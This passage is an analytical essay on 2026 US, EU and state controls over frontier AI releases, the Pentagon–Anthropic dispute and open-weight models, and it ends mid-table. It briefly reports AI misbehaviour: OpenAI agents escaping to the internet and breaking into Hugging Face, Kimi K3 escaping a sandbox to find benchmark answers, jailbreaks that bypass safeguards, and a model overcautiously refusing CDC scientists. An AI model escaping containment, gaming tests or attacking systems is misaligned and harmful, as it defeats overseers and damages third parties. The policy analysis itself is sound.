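### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners working for Anthropic inside the United States. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner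 as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately notifies one company of an extra export licence requirement. Companies can normally look up whether they need a licence in published regulations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to approve such letters. According to S&P Global (2026), Lutnick's letter had no interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore take two products away from all their users without other departments' approval.

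The administration acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview, raised concerns that people could jailbreak the new models. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards and access the model's full hacking skills. At the July hearing, Kessler wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

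CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, disputes how much danger there was. It reports that the private-sector findings the administration relied on described abilities already available in older commercial models and in open-source and Chinese ones. If so, shutting off Fable denied attackers very little. But it was reasonable to worry about a jailbreak of Fable, because Fable differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

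That worry doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Its vetted users could already use the model without the hacking safeguards, so they didn't need a jailbreak. Many of them were using it to repair software, and they lost access along with everyone else.

### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

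Mayer Brown's lawyers found three novelties in how the department applied these powers:

- It treated the model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had dealt with model weights or source code.
- It treated remote use as an export, although Fable's customers never held the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
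- It used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department didn't yet have that power. This seems to me the letter's weakest point, although the department could answer that its old opinions were about ordinary cloud software, not a tool that writes cyberattacks.

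Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that it went beyond what the law allows. Anthropic protested publicly but negotiated. It wrote that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this action did not meet that standard.

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, and also allowed access for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and determined that it now had appropriate safeguards, but Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the original concerns.

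The department withdrew the licence requirement on June 30. According to Tech Policy Press, the shutdown lasted nineteen days. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, reached after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. The government had both imposed and lifted the restriction through decisions about one company, and no court had ruled on whether it was legal.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

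OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

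This step had no legal basis beyond OpenAI's consent. The order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework, but officials hadn't written it yet. On June 26, OpenAI gave a small group of organisations access to GPT-5.6. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave the government their names and received feedback. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" and that it had agreed because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release.

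The government requested a stricter limit than OpenAI's own rules required, which was unusual because AI developers nearly always set the limits themselves. OpenAI had rated the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but never completed a working one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Mills that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, after a total delay of 13 days.

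A White House official objected to the words "green light". The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### The framework finished in August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework the order called for. It wouldn't reveal what was in it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials showed the document to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. What the public knows comes from people who were briefed on those meetings:

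- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Mills reports that the document doesn't clearly define either of those conditions.
- Models with downloadable weights are exempt, at least for now.
- During the review, the developer should limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.
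- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

It is unclear who decides which models are covered. The order gives that decision to the NSA director, but *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, describes the work as led jointly by the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, with nobody in overall charge. One person familiar with the framework told Mills that the government's definition amounts to telling companies, "you know when you're making a new frontier model". That is probably workable for a large developer, but a smaller one can't easily tell whether officials expect to hear from it.

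The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The federation also wants a standards agency to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since there are none now. This seems a sensible compromise, because the government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret but much less reason to hide how it picks the organisations that get a powerful model first.

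Smaller and open-source developers fear that the rules will favour the companies that have seen them (Fortune, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including whether a company that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which found several of the most worrying results about GPT-6 Astra.

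The framework also does little to address internal use. The limits on employees' access would cover some of this use, but only during the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then, a developer may have been using the model for months.

On July 8, the day after the government finished examining GPT-5.6, OpenAI agents got onto the internet and began the series of break-ins that reached Hugging Face. Government testers had been examining a product for customers and had no role in how OpenAI ran its own tests. Mills reports that the August framework still had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models.

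### Is it a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary only in name. Conner writes that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, calls the system an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

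The White House is right that OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. Kessler himself linked that action to companies' cooperation when a congressman asked how the government could get the next one to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process set out in the order.

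I think this answer largely settles the argument in the critics' favour. A company can still refuse, but it has to expect that the government may then require a licence. For Fable and Mythos 5, the licensing was literal and not just "in practice", because the June 12 letter required a licence.

An informal system can move fast, which is an advantage for companies. The government cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. But a company with a complaint has no published standard to cite and no appeal procedure. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

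### What other laws allow

The laws that legislators have actually passed are more open than this, but most of them are weaker.

| Rule | Can officials stop a release? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | No, since a developer can decline the review | Only by agreement, through limits on staff access during the review |
| Export-control letter | In effect, by requiring a licence for foreign users | Yes, for foreign employees |
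| EU AI Act | Not in advance, but they can restrict or withdraw a model | In part: risk assessment starts with training |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, through confidential summaries of risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It mainly concerns deployment |

The EU AI Act is the strongest of the three laws. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators, but they don't need approval before a release. If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

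The Act's code of practice gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows what a developer might promise. The developer would start assessing risks when pretraining begins, and would run lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubled and before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. It would continue development, sale or use only while it judged the risk acceptable, and would send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

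These duties begin much earlier in a company's internal work than a review in the last 30 days before release. But they apply to models that a company offers in Europe, so a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to sell, could fall outside them. The developer also decides for itself what risk is acceptable, at least until the Commission intervenes.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report certain serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can't use these summaries to stop anything. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. Mills notes that the incident rules in state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

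New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to PJ Media (2026), a conservative opinion site, the act created an Office of AI Transparency within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee how large developers deploy their most capable models. Like California's law, the act relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and developers don't need the office's permission to release a model. A permanent office with its own staff may matter more than the fines, because someone has to read the plans and reports and notice when they are wrong.

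Neither state could have done what the Commerce Department did in June. The European Commission could have reached a similar result within Europe, but it would have had to evaluate the model and give reasons.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to give federal power over AI models a proper legal basis. As of the end of November 2026, none of their proposals had become law.

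Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it on a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies. Companies could still release a model without government approval.

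The duty to maintain a working switch may be the more useful half of the bill. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, a government order would have gone to the same staff, who had the same broken mechanism.

A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

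The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as would a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Yicai reports that OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the states' laws. Anthropic opposes removing those laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. A company subject to both California's and New York's laws would benefit from a single set of rules. But if Congress overrode the states and then left the federal power weak or unused, the public would lose the disclosures it has now.

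Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most drastic measure on September 23, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would stop companies from building such a system, even if they didn't plan to release it. Courts would need a precise definition of superintelligence, which would be difficult to write because models already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others.

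Two weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed six principles for regulating frontier AI, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

### Should the state control releases?

The best argument for state control is that a developer bears only part of the harm if it misjudges a model. OpenAI's leadership decided on its own that the remaining risk from GPT-6 Astra was low enough, but the owners of hospitals and power grids would suffer most from a mistake. Governments routinely refuse to let a company decide this alone for a new medicine or airliner.

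Competition is another reason for a rule that covers every developer. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals might not pause too, and such a rule would remove that excuse. In June, officials instead dealt with one company at a time. A letter that stops a single developer gives its competitors an advantage, and a company that expects such a letter has a reason to win favor with officials as well as to make its model safer.

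Governments may also know things that companies don't. The NSA can compare a model's attacks with the weaknesses it knows about in American and foreign systems, which no developer could do from public information.

Opponents worry most about how officials would use the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the June order was a step in the right direction. But he told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract. Conner imagines the administration approving the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats' committee. Nobody has shown that officials singled out Anthropic for political reasons, but nobody can rule it out either, because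 the standard is secret.

Conner proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Such a law would address most of the complaints about the June restrictions, which were mainly about secrecy and improvisation. It would still have to survive a constitutional challenge, because American courts may treat parts of an AI model, or what people write with it, as protected speech. The White House itself said in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

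Delays can also do harm. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The thirteen-day delay to GPT-5.6 was not ruinous, and OpenAI has since imposed longer delays on itself. The nineteen-day shutdown was more harmful because it came without warning, after customers had begun to rely on the models. It also deprived US allies of a tool for their cyber defences. The government can avoid this kind of damage by reviewing models before launch, which is a reason to prefer an orderly approval system to an emergency letter.

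American reviews can't reach Chinese developers. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the August framework works because companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". The exemption for open-weight models leaves a similar gap within the US. These gaps weaken the case for long delays, because a dangerous ability may soon be available elsewhere. A short delay can still help, since defenders can use a few weeks to repair software, as the Glasswing partners did.

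Controls applied at release may also come too late, as they would have for the attack on Hugging Face. The power in the Kill Switch Act would presumably cover an unreleased model, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could use it only after learning that something was wrong.

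## The Pentagon and Anthropic on who sets a military AI's limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on its models. When Anthropic refused to remove the last two, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and began taking its models out of military systems. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline because officials worried that people could get round the models' safeguards.

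### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for military customers, who could use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over the dispute.

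The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). As an example of what autonomous warfare could mean, the decision describes Claude identifying a military target, determining that it meets the criteria for an attack and launching the weapon, all by itself.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

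Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He wrote that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

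The operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the dispute worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about the operation had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to its technology being used in the operation.

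### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

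Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that the military must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

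Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, they disagreed mainly about who would decide, and much less about what the military had planned.

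### Contract terms, safeguards and training

Anthropic's limits were of three kinds, and the Pentagon had different powers over each, though both sides often argued as if the limits were all the same kind.

| Limit | How it applied to the Pentagon's Claude | What the Pentagon could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Banned the two uses | Negotiate, or buy from someone else |
| Safeguards run by the developer | A monitor scored the risk of each request but couldn't block anything | Little need to change it, since Anthropic couldn't see the scores |
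| Trained-in restraints | Came with the model | Test each version and reject it, or ask Anthropic to train a different one |

The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic has supplied for national security work since March 2025. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't change the model, shut it down or read the requests. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the two bans, and it would probably have learned of a violation, such as an officer using Claude to track Americans, from the press.

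Less is public about how Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's. Lin found that "some" of the commercial protections also exist on Claude Gov. An episode from 2025 shows why agencies want a separate version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can get in the way of a government scientist who studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode against the company in court, though Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled it.

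Deleting the two bans from the contract would not have changed Claude's training, so the model might still have refused some lawful military requests. The Pentagon couldn't have fixed that with a contract clause. It got Claude through Anthropic's partners and relied on Anthropic to train each new version.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that each let the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It had to file in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

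| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: preliminary injunction against the government | April 8: no suspension of the designation |
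| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

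In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain back doors. In court the government backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was left arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

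Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. They had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and in April they discussed working with the company on Mythos. She concluded they had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the newer law much more broadly. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch off a delivered model, but it could put new restraints into the next one. Because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", it would eventually have to accept new versions.

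The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that Hegseth acted only when the company turned down the clause. The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

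Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because in the law it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

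The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refused clause triggered the exclusion from military systems. But it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin also ruled on those wider orders.

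The weak point in the majority's reasoning is that it covers too many companies. Every developer trains restraints into its models and changes them with each version. If motive doesn't matter, almost any AI supplier could be a supply chain risk whenever the Pentagon dislikes one of its restraints. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its October 13 petition for rehearing by the full court, writing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

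For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The full court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed against the March injunction in California.

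### Whose decision should it be?

The Pentagon has a strong argument from democracy. Congress can pass laws on surveillance and weapons, courts can enforce them, and voters can remove the people in charge but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own rules to the law, officers would need to know the moral views of a dozen companies before planning an operation.

Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. Still, if Michael's account is right, the offer was a poor one, because nobody should have to call a software company during a missile attack.

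Anthropic's argument is strongest on autonomous weapons, where it rests on reliability. A developer that has seen its model fail in thousands of tests can reasonably refuse to supply it for a job where the same failure would kill someone. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, so it could check the model's reliability itself, but it has less experience of how the model fails.

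Amodei's argument about surveillance is more political. He made one technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main complaint was that the law is out of date. An AI company has no special authority to settle that. His complaint is a good reason for Congress to change the law, and in the meantime Anthropic can still decline to take part.

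These positions are compatible as long as either side can walk away. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had offered to help it leave. The best argument for doing more than ending the contract is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon couldn't get rid of it by letting its contract lapse. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. That justifies keeping Claude out of defence work, but not a boycott of Anthropic's other business.

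### What the Pentagon asked of other suppliers

Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same "any lawful use" clause in any new deal. Under that clause, the supplier adds no limits beyond those set by law. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. As the head of a rival company, Amodei was not a neutral judge of the deal. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was relying on a technical safeguard, whereas Anthropic had insisted on a contractual ban.

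It isn't obvious whether technical safeguards or contractual bans protect people better. A technical safeguard can block a request, which Anthropic's contract could not. But mass surveillance may consist of millions of ordinary-looking requests to match a name with an address, and a filter that checks them one at a time may let them all through. A contractual ban covers the whole programme, but it works only if the customer complies.

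Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The case matters to their employers too. Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same designation. A supplier that accepts the clause now and later finds a dangerous fault in its model may hesitate to ask for a new limit.

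## Models whose weights anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides which of its limits to keep, and doesn't have to negotiate with the developer to remove the others. By contrast, the Pentagon spent months trying to make Anthropic drop its last two limits on Claude.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall them, ban a user or make anyone install a safer version. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer in June, but no company could do that to a model that people run on their own machines.

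People who download a model also choose how to contain it. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The testers could fix their sandbox, but everyone else who runs K3 needs one too, and Moonshot can't check whether they have one.

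Users can bypass the restraints trained into a downloadable model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3's successor gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its restraints.

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is far too large to run on a home computer. It has about 3 trillion learned numbers, which would fill three terabytes even at one byte each. Cloud companies rent out machines that can run it, and the running costs can be low. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the model attack simulated company networks, each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

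An open-weight model is also less open than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Users can alter these models, but they can't rebuild them or check what they were trained on.

### Three releases in late 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that by November 5 Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October, and Amazon published those of Ergo on December 1.

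Moonshot says it removed hacking-related material from the data and exercises it used to train K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth, but the rest of the new training still raised it to more than double K3's 33.3%.

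Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that means the frontier of downloadable models, the cuts kept the released version from setting a new high, which the uncut version would have done. The score to beat, by Moonshot's count, was 85.7%, from an open model by its Chinese rival DeepSeek. If the frontier includes closed models, the rule is very weak, because it allows Moonshot to publish an ability without filters or account checks once OpenAI or Anthropic sells the same ability with them.

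In its launch post, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with its rivals on coding, science and office work. It says customers wanted open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company will identify, assess and manage severe risks. Amazon judges its own model under this framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic do under theirs. But if Amazon finds it has made a mistake, it cannot withdraw the copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can still withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

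No American official had to approve Ergo, since the White House's August framework exempts models with downloadable weights. Mistral didn't need approval for Large 4 either, because the EU AI Act doesn't require any before a release. The European Commission could later order Mistral to withdraw the model from the market, but that wouldn't affect copies already on other people's computers.

In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that discover software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If the draft becomes law, Moonshot will need to know whether putting a general-purpose model on an American website counts as exporting such a tool. China's existing rules, from 2023, require many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to register with the internet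 regulator and undergo a security assessment. Those rules apply to services inside China and don't restrict what a foreigner does with a downloaded copy.

Government testers have sometimes examined an open model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AISI tested K3 in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out on December 8, about five weeks after that model's weights, too late to affect the decision to release them.

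### How far behind the open models are

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo was 177.

The research group Epoch AI published a longer estimate for cybersecurity on October 16. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's capability index that measures hacking ability. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

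Some of the difference comes from timing, because K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Barry's estimate. Some also comes from the subject being measured. On its general index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, two or three months shorter than its figure for hacking. Closed models had improved at hacking unusually quickly that spring, so open developers had more to catch up on.

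The choice of tests can change the answer by months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can practise for a public test, and its questions may end up in their training data. Amazon's comparison of models includes both kinds:

| Test (scores in %) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
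|---|---|---|---|---|
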